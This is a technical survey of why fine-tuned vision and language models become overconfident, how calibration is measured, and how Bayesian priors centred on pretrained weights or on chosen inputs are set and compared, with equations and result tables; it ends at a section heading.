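# Uncertainty-aware priors for fine-tuning vision and language models

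## Overconfidence after fine-tuning and how it is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task. Pretraining typically uses a very large, general collection of images or text, while the fine-tuning set may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples. Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on the task with a small fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch. It also tends to make the model more confident than its accuracy justifies, especially on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, where users would most want to know that a prediction may be wrong.

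Uncertainty-aware priors are one proposed remedy for overconfidence. A prior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters that the designer chooses before using the fine-tuning data. An uncertainty-aware prior gives high density to parameters whose predictions are uncertain on inputs unlike those data, so training penalizes confident predictions on such inputs.

Fine-tuning can change every parameter or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for large models, freezes each chosen pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ the layer adds to $W_0$. If $W_0$ is $n \times d$, then $B$ is $n \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$ for a small rank $r$. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer at rank 8 therefore has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of about 16.8 million.

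### Why training pushes confidence above accuracy

A classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

A model predicts the class to which it assigns the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The same definitions apply to a language model answering a multiple-choice question, with the option letters as classes.

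Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\log p_y$ over the examples, where $y$ is the correct class. An example's loss is 0.105 if the correct class receives probability 0.9, 0.010 if it receives 0.99, and 4.6 if it receives 0.01. NLL also serves as a metric on test data, where lower is better. A few confident errors can dominate the average, so test NLL can rise while accuracy improves. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) reports this result after LoRA fine-tuning on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems.

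Once a model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits changes no prediction but lowers the loss on every example, because it doubles the correct class's lead over each rival. With a single rival, a lead of 2 gives the correct class probability 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives it 0.98. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so further training keeps raising confidence, even though the model will still make errors on new inputs, which the training loss does not measure. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave this explanation of why large networks become overconfident. A large network reaches this stage sooner on a small dataset, because it fits the data quickly and each further pass repeats examples on which it can gain little but confidence.

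Their training curves show that a network's accuracy can improve while its predicted probabilities get worse. In a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which test negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose.

### Expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

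$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, and the second has 40 with mean confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.55. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$, which most papers would report as 11%. The model is overconfident in both bins, but ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Some vision models tuned on a few examples per class tend to be underconfident.

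The measured calibration error depends on how predictions are binned, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) computed the error both with equal-width bins and with bins holding equal numbers of predictions. For one calibration method on a set of school science questions, the same model had an error of 3.98% with equal-width bins and 9.98% with equal-count bins. The number of bins also varies. Guo and colleagues used 15 and Xie and colleagues used 20, so a difference of a percentage point or two between papers carries little information.

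Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on 5,994 images of 200 bird species and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.19%. The same procedure on 8,041 images of cars gave an ECE of 4.3%.

### What the model already knew

Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from a network that has fitted its training set. A pretrained language model may be in that position before fine-tuning begins, because it can already answer many of the training questions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, a paper at the ACL computational linguistics conference, tested what this does to calibration. (They call it the model's prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in pretraining, which is a different thing from a prior distribution.)

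They first asked the model each training question many times, using ten prompts with four worked examples each and both deterministic and random decoding. A question counted as known if the model always answered it correctly under deterministic decoding, and as unknown if it never answered correctly under either kind of decoding. They then built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with ratios of unknown to known questions from 5:0 to 0:5. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on each set and tested it on OpenBookQA and two other question sets.

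Calibration worsened on all three test sets, including the familiar one, as the share of known questions in the training data rose. Even an increase from none to one in five made it worse. Test accuracy and confidence rose together when all the training questions were unknown, but when all were known, accuracy levelled off by about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. After training on known questions, average confidence exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. At step 600, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions. The calibration pattern also appeared in three other models and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

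Ordinary fine-tuning sets mix the two kinds of question. With LoRA and no correction, Wang and colleagues measured the following for Llama3-8B:

| Fine-tuning set | Training examples | Test accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 580 | 78.0 | 20.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4 | 16.5 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5 | 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8 | 11.2 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1 | 9.5 |

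ECE falls steadily down the table, mostly because models fine-tuned on the larger sets make fewer mistakes; their certainty changes much less. A model that put probability 1 on every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. In all five rows the ECE is within about four points of the error rate, and on both Winogrande sets and BoolQ it is within 1.5, so these models are close to certain of nearly every answer.

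The experiment does not separate the effect of new knowledge from that of difficulty, because questions that a model never gets right are harder than average and some may have wrong labels. The finding also does not provide a general rule for choosing data, since deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead penalised confidence only on examples that the model had already mastered. The version with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct answer slightly below 1, reduced ECE on OpenBookQA from 11.2% to 2.5% without loss of accuracy.

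Calibration can worsen late in fine-tuning even when accuracy barely changes. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late checkpoint, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.82% to 6.33%. Large-scale instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can also improve accuracy while worsening calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 3.7% and a rise in ECE of 13.1% across six models.

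Some fine-tuned models, however, are not overconfident. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model to predict "likes" in Luxembourgish data reduced ECE to 0.56% at an accuracy of 76%. Expected NLL is lowest when a model predicts the true conditional probabilities, so training improves calibration as long as the model is learning regularities and has not begun to memorise examples. The amount of data alone does not determine whether memorisation begins. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an ECE of 9.6% for a classifier trained on a tenth of the available rows and 4.1% for one trained on a fifth, but mean confidence still exceeded accuracy by 6.6 points on the full set. Differences between training-set sizes were also about as large as those between random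 seeds.

### Bayesian inference over parameters

If the training loss alone rewards certainty without limit, something has to be added to it, and Bayesian inference supplies a principled form for the addition. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the fine-tuning data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior $p(\theta)$ with the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, the probability that a model with those parameters assigns to the observed labels:

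$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, and the $\theta$ with the highest posterior density is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The denominator does not depend on $\theta$, so after taking logarithms we can find this estimate by maximising $\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta)$. The logarithm of the prior therefore acts as a penalty alongside the ordinary training loss.

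Most practitioners already use such a prior. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the parameters, and for a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\log \mathcal{N}(\theta;\, 0,\, \sigma^2 I) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 + \text{constant},$$

so weight decay is MAP estimation with a zero-mean Gaussian prior. It has some effect on calibration. In a network trained from scratch, Guo and colleagues found that ECE kept falling as they strengthened weight decay, well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. But the prior expresses a preference about the sizes of numbers inside the network, and has nothing direct to say about which inputs deserve an uncertain answer.

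A MAP estimate is still a single model. Full Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings in proportion to their posterior density, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

The approximation on the right uses $S$ parameter settings drawn from the posterior. Samplawski and colleagues use ten in their benchmark, so each prediction needs ten passes through the model.

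For a neural network nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member $q(\theta)$ of a simple family, for example independent Gaussians with an adjustable mean and variance for each parameter. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. The divergence from the true posterior is itself out of reach, but a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem gets round the difficulty:

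$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\bigr)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\bigr).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising the first bracket, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), shrinks the last term by the same amount. A program can estimate both parts of the ELBO, which is how well parameters drawn from $q$ fit the data minus how far $q$ has moved from the prior. The same objective also works with distributions over the network's outputs instead of its parameters. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) sets out both versions.

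Averaging over parameters makes it possible to separate two sources of uncertainty. One is label noise, as when two competent annotators disagree about a blurred photograph, which more training data will not reduce. The other is uncertainty about the parameters, which more data of the right kind would reduce. Predictive entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures total uncertainty. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

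If two posterior draws in a two-class problem both predict 50:50, the averaged prediction is 50:50 with entropy 0.69, and all of the uncertainty comes from the labels. If one draw predicts 99:1 and the other 1:99, the average and its entropy are the same, but each draw has an entropy of only 0.06. The remaining 0.63 comes from disagreement between parameter settings. A single fine-tuned model gives the total entropy but no way to split it into these two parts.

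### Cheaper substitutes

The usual baselines are methods that avoid priors and posteriors or approximate them simply. Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's logits by a single number $T$, fitted on held-out data by minimising NLL. This preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy does not change. It reduced ECE from 9.19% to 1.85% for Guo and colleagues' bird classifier.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several copies of a model, each trained from a different random seed. Training compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of copies, although with LoRA the copies can share the frozen pretrained weights.

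Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time and averages the predictions from several passes. Each random pattern of dropped units acts as a crude sample of the parameters, which is why the method can be interpreted as a form of variational inference.

### Flagging errors and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed model can often pass a case to a person. How well this works depends on whether the model is less confident in the predictions it gets wrong, which calibration alone does not determine. Selective prediction tests this by letting the model decline its most uncertain cases and measuring its accuracy on the rest. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of cases answered, as that fraction goes from near zero to one.

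If four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the successive accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and the area is their mean, 0.85. If the wrong answer came last, the area would be 0.94 at the same overall accuracy. More accurate models also score higher whatever their ordering, so the area is easiest to interpret when comparing models of similar accuracy. The ordering can be unstable during fine-tuning. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the prediction rejection ratio, a related score, dropped by as much as 0.29 from one pass over the data to the next.

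The standard measure of how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score, such as predictive entropy, than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures of 0.77 and 0.85 from Wang and colleagues are also AUROC values, but for separating wrong answers from right ones.

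Test inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways, which call for different behaviour from the model. Under covariate shift, the inputs are distributed differently from the training inputs, but the labels keep their meaning. For example, a bird classifier trained on sharp photographs might receive blurred ones of the same species. A correct answer still exists, so accuracy, NLL and ECE all apply, and a good model's confidence drops as much as its accuracy. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model was never trained on, as when the bird classifier receives a picture of a car. Every available answer is wrong, so the model should flag the input, and AUROC measures how well it does this.

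Overconfidence grows quickly even under the milder kind of distribution shift. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.5%. On commonsense questions, its ECE was 25% and its accuracy was 72%.

A model can be well calibrated on familiar data and still fail to detect semantic shift. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of familiar inputs and reports confidence 0.9 on every input has an ECE of zero on familiar data. But it also reports 0.9 for inputs from new classes, such as the car, so its AUROC for separating them from familiar inputs is 0.5.

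Real methods show a weaker form of the same failure. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Xie and colleagues tried margin-based label smoothing, which penalises the model when its top logit exceeds the others by more than a set margin. ECE fell from 5.54% to 1.42% with accuracy unchanged, but AUROC for detecting images from a different collection, CIFAR-10, fell from 85.0% to 81.6%. Three other calibration methods in the comparison also lowered both ECE and AUROC. The two sets of figures may not come from the same network, because the calibration figures are for a 50-layer network trained from scratch and the paper does not name the network used for detection. The method that Xie and colleagues propose, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of an early checkpoint, improved both measures, with an ECE of 1.38% and an AUROC of 86.5%.

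## Priors centred on the pretrained weights

The zero-mean Gaussian prior behind weight decay is a sensible default for a network trained from scratch, because we have no reason to expect a particular weight to be positive or negative. It poorly describes what we know about a pretrained network, whose weights already produce useful features. The prior assigns the highest density to setting every weight to zero, which would destroy those features.

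Standard fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point and does not include them in the objective. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, point out that a perfect optimiser would reach the same solution from any starting point, apart from ties between equally good minima. Real training runs are short, so the final weights depend on the starting point, but nothing in the objective keeps them near it. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, found that fine-tuning can move some weights far from their pretrained values, losing knowledge that the new task may need.

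### The L2-SP penalty

Li and colleagues kept the squared penalty and moved its centre. A fine-tuned classifier has two parts: a backbone with weights $w$, which turns an input into a vector of features, and a new final layer, the head, with weights $V$, which turns the features into logits. Pretraining supplies values $\mu$ for the backbone but none for the head, so the penalty treats them differently:

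$$\Omega(w, V) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w - \mu\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert V\rVert_2^2.$$

They called this penalty L2-SP, for "starting point". Minimizing the sum of the training loss over all examples plus this penalty gives the MAP estimate under the priors $w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \lambda I)$ and $V \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau I)$, with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$ and $\tau = 1/\beta$. A small $\lambda$ keeps the backbone close to its pretrained values, while a large one barely constrains it. Chelba and Acero had used the same kind of prior in 2006 to restore capitalization in text.

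Suppose, for example, that a weight has a pretrained value of 0.8 and the fine-tuning data contribute a loss of $\frac{h}{2}(w - 1)^2$, where $h$ measures how strongly the data constrain the weight. With a penalty of $\frac{\alpha}{2}(w - m)^2$, the best value is $(h + \alpha m)/(h + \alpha)$. If $h = \alpha$, weight decay ($m = 0$) gives 0.5 and L2-SP ($m = 0.8$) gives 0.9. If the data don't constrain the weight at all ($h = 0$), weight decay sets it to 0 and L2-SP leaves it at 0.8. On a small dataset, $h$ is close to 0 for most weights.

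L2-SP applies the same penalty strength to every backbone weight's squared distance from its pretrained value. Li and colleagues also tried multiplying each squared distance by an estimate of the Fisher information, which is large for weights whose changes strongly affect the pretrained model's predictions on the pretraining inputs. This corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a separate variance for each weight. In tests on images of objects, indoor scenes and dog breeds, all the penalties centred on the pretrained weights did better than ordinary weight decay. Li and colleagues recommended plain L2-SP as the baseline for later work.

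### Learning the shape of the prior

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues learned the prior's covariance from pretraining as well as its mean. They reasoned from Bayes' theorem that the posterior after the pretraining data becomes the prior for the fine-tuning data.

The first step is to approximate the pretraining posterior by a Gaussian. A full covariance matrix is out of the question, since a 50-layer ResNet, the image network they mostly used, has over 23 million backbone weights, and the matrix would have more than 500 trillion entries. They used an existing method called SWAG, which continues training from the pretrained checkpoint, records the weights at intervals, and fits a Gaussian to the recorded values. The mean $\mu$ is their average, and the covariance is

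$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_{\text{LR}}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{LR}} = \frac{1}{k-1}QQ^\top.$$

The diagonal part holds a variance for each weight. The columns of $Q$ are the last $k$ recorded deviations from the mean, with $k = 5$, so the low-rank part describes $k$ directions in which many weights vary together. Fitting the Gaussian takes about a quarter of one pass over ImageNet, and anyone can reuse the result for other tasks.

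These directions are useful only if moving the weights along them also does little harm on the new task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this by training a head for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and then shifting the backbone weights along the five leading directions of $\Sigma$. Test loss rose much less than when they shifted the weights equally far in random directions. A prior with this covariance therefore allows the most movement in the directions that increase the loss least.

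The second step is to widen the Gaussian by replacing $\Sigma$ with $\lambda\Sigma$, where $\lambda \geq 1$. Widening is needed because the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets come from different distributions; if they came from the same one, the unwidened posterior would be the right prior. The pretraining posterior narrows with every additional pretraining example. After a million photographs, it leaves little uncertainty about the best weights for the pretraining task, but the best weights for a different task may still be uncertain. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on held-out data from a grid that ran up to a billion. Too small a value hurt accuracy much more than too large a value, because a very wide prior has little effect and training reverts to ordinary fine-tuning from the pretrained weights.

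The last step combines this prior with the fine-tuning data, using a zero-mean Gaussian prior for the head. Maximising the posterior gives a MAP estimate and takes about as much compute as standard fine-tuning. Alternatively, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior by adding momentum and calibrated noise to gradient steps, so that the weights move through the posterior instead of settling at its peak. Predictions are then averaged over ten samples.

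On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training images, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported a test error of 36.8% for standard fine-tuning, 26.8% for the MAP estimate with the learned prior, and 21.6% for sampling with it. An ensemble of standard fine-tuned models had an error of 32.3%. Gains were smaller on segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. On PASCAL VOC, sampling with the learned prior raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 73.2% to 74.2%.

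Sampling with the learned prior gave the lowest test NLL and the best calibration of the methods they compared. Sampling with a zero-mean prior was less accurate than standard fine-tuning but had a lower NLL, so they concluded that standard fine-tuning was badly miscalibrated.

### What tuning the baseline did to the gain

In *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) set out to test whether these gains carried over to medical images but could not reproduce the weak baseline. They used the same network and released pretrained weights and covariance. They tuned the learning rate and prior strength separately for each method and each training set, holding out a fifth of the images for validation and then retraining on all of them. The learned-covariance prior had one more setting to tune than the others, which gave it a slight advantage.

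The table compares test error on CIFAR-10 in the two papers. The figures of Harvey and colleagues are averages over three random training sets.

| Paper and method | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues: standard | 61.0 | 36.8 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues: learned covariance, MAP | 49.3 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues: learned covariance, sampling | 43.1 | 21.6 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
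| Harvey and colleagues: standard | 43.8 | 19.1 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Harvey and colleagues: L2-SP | 43.3 | 18.1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Harvey and colleagues: learned covariance, MAP | 41.3 | 16.5 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

At 1,000 images, the benefit of the learned prior shrank from 10 points to 2.6, while the baseline improved by almost 18. Properly tuned standard fine-tuning performed about as well as the original paper's sampled posterior at 100 images and better at every larger dataset size. Harvey and colleagues did not run the sampling method themselves, so it might also improve with more tuning.

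Harvey and colleagues could not establish why the original baseline was so weak, because the released code did not record which images the original team used or how they tuned the settings. Their best guess is the tuning. They found two errors in the code. It multiplied the low-rank part of the covariance by $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$, and it applied ordinary weight decay on top of the learned prior, pulling the backbone towards zero and towards $\mu$ at once. Both errors affect the learned prior, so neither explains the weak baseline. They also cite another group's experiment in which standard fine-tuning on 1,000 images also reached about 80% accuracy, although it started from a network pretrained with labels.

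The benefit of an informative prior varied a good deal between datasets. With ten training images per class, test accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Standard (%) | L2-SP (%) | Learned covariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Oxford Flowers | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.9 |

Only the aircraft images showed a large gain, and it came from the prior's mean, since L2-SP did as well as the prior with a learned covariance. The gain disappeared with 50 images per class. On photographs of skin lesions, the medical case that prompted the study, the informative priors changed AUROC by at most one point. With one image per class, they often did worse than standard fine-tuning, but hyperparameters can hardly be tuned in that setting because holding out a class's only image removes the class from training.

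The effect on test NLL was similarly uneven. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the NLL was 0.71 for standard fine-tuning, 0.68 for L2-SP and 0.58 for the learned covariance. With 100 images of skin lesions, the learned covariance was worst, at 1.35 against 1.16 for the other two, and its three runs ranged from 0.89 to 1.90. These results also cast some doubt on the earlier finding about calibration. If the standard baseline in *Pre-Train Your Loss* was poorly tuned for accuracy, its probabilities were probably worse than they needed to be.

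Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attributed their gains to the learned prior moving the minimum of the training objective closer to the minimum of the test loss. Harvey and colleagues measured the distance between these minima for three training sets of 1,000 images. The learned prior brought the minima closer in one case, made little difference in another and moved them further apart in the third. Harvey and colleagues recommend standard fine-tuning or L2-SP as the default, and suggest trying the learned covariance when a couple of points of accuracy on a small dataset are worth the extra effort.

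### Setting the strength of the prior

All of these methods need a value for $\lambda$, and minimising the training loss cannot determine it, because that loss is always lowest with no penalty. The usual solution is a grid search, which trains the model once for each candidate value and keeps the value that does best on held-out data. This leaves fewer labelled examples for training, and the grid must contain a good value. For the learned-covariance prior, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ from 1 upwards, while later work with the same prior and datasets searched between 0.00001 and 0.001.

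A Bayesian alternative is to choose the $\lambda$ that maximises the evidence, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \lambda)$, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over parameters drawn from the prior. A very narrow prior excludes the parameters that fit the data, and a very wide one spreads its density over parameters that mostly fit badly, so the evidence is highest at an intermediate width. Computing the evidence requires only the training data, but it can't be done exactly for a large network, so the natural substitute is a lower bound on the evidence, the ELBO.

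Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, took this route with the simplest approximate posterior available, a Gaussian with mean $\bar{w}$ and a single variance $\bar\sigma^2$ shared by all weights. The best $\lambda$ then has a closed form. For L2-SP with $F$ backbone weights it is

$$\lambda^* = \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{F}\lVert \bar w - \mu\rVert_2^2,$$

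which is the average squared distance from the pretrained weights to weights drawn from the approximate posterior. Training can update $\lambda$ with this formula as it goes, with no separate runs.

With the ordinary ELBO, this procedure fails badly. A 50-layer network fine-tuned on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached a test accuracy of 28.6%. It fails because the expected log-likelihood is a sum over training examples and the KL divergence is a sum over weights, and the network has over 23,000 weights for every example.

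The divergence can far outweigh the gain from fitting the data. Substituting $\lambda^*$ into the divergence gives $\frac{F}{2}\log(1 + m^2/\bar\sigma^2)$ for the backbone, where $m$ is the root-mean-square distance that the weights have moved. If $m$ equals $\bar\sigma$, the divergence is about 8 million. Going from uniform guesses to perfect predictions on 1,000 images in ten classes improves the log-likelihood by only $1{,}000 \times \log 10 \approx 2{,}300$. To keep the divergence below that gain, $m$ can be at most about 1.4% of $\bar\sigma$, so the random variation in the weights is much larger than any change they learn. The ELBO is therefore highest when the model stays close to the prior and does not fit the data.

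Harvey and colleagues prove a version of this for a regression model with $D$ parameters, $N$ examples and a prior variance of 1. As $D$ grows with $N$ fixed, the best shared variance approaches 1, the value it would have with no data. The approximation is partly at fault, since the true posterior of the same model, with a full covariance matrix, fits the data well. A single shared variance cannot be small for the few combinations of parameters that the data determine and large for the rest.

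Their remedy is to multiply the likelihood term by a factor $\kappa$:

$$J = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\Bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\bigr), \qquad \kappa = \frac{D}{N}.$$

This data-emphasised ELBO is the ordinary ELBO for a dataset containing $\kappa$ copies of every example. Dividing the divergence by $\kappa$ gives the same solution. Other methods down-weight the divergence in this way for different purposes. In the regression model, setting $\kappa = D/N$ keeps the best variance below 1 however large $D$ becomes. In the CIFAR-10 example, this setting raised test accuracy from 28.6% to 87.3%.

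An earlier paper, *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024), gives a second justification. For classifiers, the log probability of a label is never positive, so multiplying it by a number above 1 cannot raise the objective, which therefore remains a lower bound on the log evidence. This guarantee is weak, because a very loose bound may not peak at the same $\lambda$ as the evidence.

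The new method is much faster than grid search. The grid search for L2-SP covered six strengths for the backbone, six for the head and four learning rates, and its 144 training runs took 88.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The new method searched only the four learning rates and took 2.2 hours. For the learned-covariance prior, grid search took 148.7 hours and the new method took 2.4. The time saved depends on the grid being replaced. The earlier paper reported 16 hours for the L2-SP search, which is about how long the search would take if the backbone and head shared one strength, since it would then need only 24 runs.

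For L2-SP on CIFAR-10 with the same 50-layer network, Harvey and colleagues compared the two approaches:

| Training images | Accuracy, grid search (%) | Accuracy, data-emphasised ELBO (%) | NLL, grid search | NLL, data-emphasised ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

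Accuracy barely changes, but NLL is worse at every size, so for this network the saving comes with somewhat worse predicted probabilities. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image network, however, NLL was within 0.01 of grid search from 1,000 images upwards, and with a vision transformer it was better than grid search at 100 images (0.36 against 0.46). With 1,000 images, the 50-layer network had an ECE of 5.5%, compared with 26.1% under the ordinary ELBO, but the paper gives no ECE for grid search.

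The choice of pretrained model affected accuracy far more than the choice of prior in these experiments. On 370 pet photographs, using a grid search, a network pretrained with labels reached 87.6% accuracy with the zero-mean prior, 88.0% with L2-SP and 87.9% with the learned-covariance prior. The self-supervised network from the earlier studies, which was pretrained on images without labels, reached 58.3% with the learned-covariance prior.

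### Closeness in weights and confidence on an input

Like weight decay, these priors do not depend on inputs. Each assigns a density to a set of weights according to its distance from $\mu$, regardless of what the resulting model predicts on a blurred photograph or an unknown species. Unless a prior refers directly to the model's outputs, it encourages uncertain predictions on such inputs only if closeness to the pretrained weights happens to produce them.

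A prior centred on the pretrained weights may not prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, partly because it does not cover the classification head. Suppose a two-class model keeps its backbone exactly at the pretrained weights $\mu$, and an image from an unknown class gives one logit a lead of 0.5, for a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying the head's weights by ten raises the lead to 5 and the confidence to 0.993, while the backbone penalty stays at zero. The separate penalty on the head discourages large weights, but it lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The head did not exist during pretraining, so the pretrained weights can't be used to set its scale.

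Distance from $\mu$ can also be large when the predictions have not changed. In the many networks that use ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights moves the weights away from $\mu$ but leaves every prediction the same. A learned covariance handles this better than plain distance because it allows more movement in directions that hardly affect the pretraining loss. But that loss depends on the pretraining data and is a poor guide to how the new classifier will treat inputs from outside its classes.

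Sampling from the posterior could help, because the sampled models may disagree on inputs far from the data, but the published tests provide little evidence of whether they do. The only distribution shift that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested was CIFAR-10.1, a new set of 2,000 photographs in the same ten classes. This is a mild covariate shift, so the test could not show how well the model detects semantic shift. With 1,000 training images, sampling with the learned prior had an error of 43% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 52% for the standard baseline, which Harvey and colleagues later improved on. In a small regression problem where Harvey and colleagues could compute the true posterior, the data-emphasised ELBO matched the posterior's uncertainty well near the training points but underestimated it further away.

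## Priors that ask for uncertainty on chosen inputs

A network's weights determine its outputs, so a prior over weights can express a preference about outputs. The designer picks context points, which are inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, and gives high density to weights whose predictions on these points are uncertain. Context points don't need true labels. The hard part is turning this preference into a density that a training program can compute.

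### Invented observations as a prior

Hafner and colleagues used an early and direct approach in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018), training a network on both real and invented data. The invented inputs were training inputs with added noise, each paired with a very broad distribution of possible outputs. The distribution over weights that fits the invented data acts as the prior for the real data. This prior makes predictions vary widely outside the training distribution, which would be hard to achieve by specifying a density for each weight.

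The paper compares this to a standard technique in statistics. A Beta(3, 3) prior on a coin's probability of heads has the same effect on the MAP estimate as adding two heads and two tails to the data. After four real tosses, all heads, the estimate is 6/8 = 0.75 instead of 1. Invented observations with varied outcomes pull the estimate away from certainty, and their influence fades as real observations accumulate.

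### Bayesian fine-tuning with an ordinary prior

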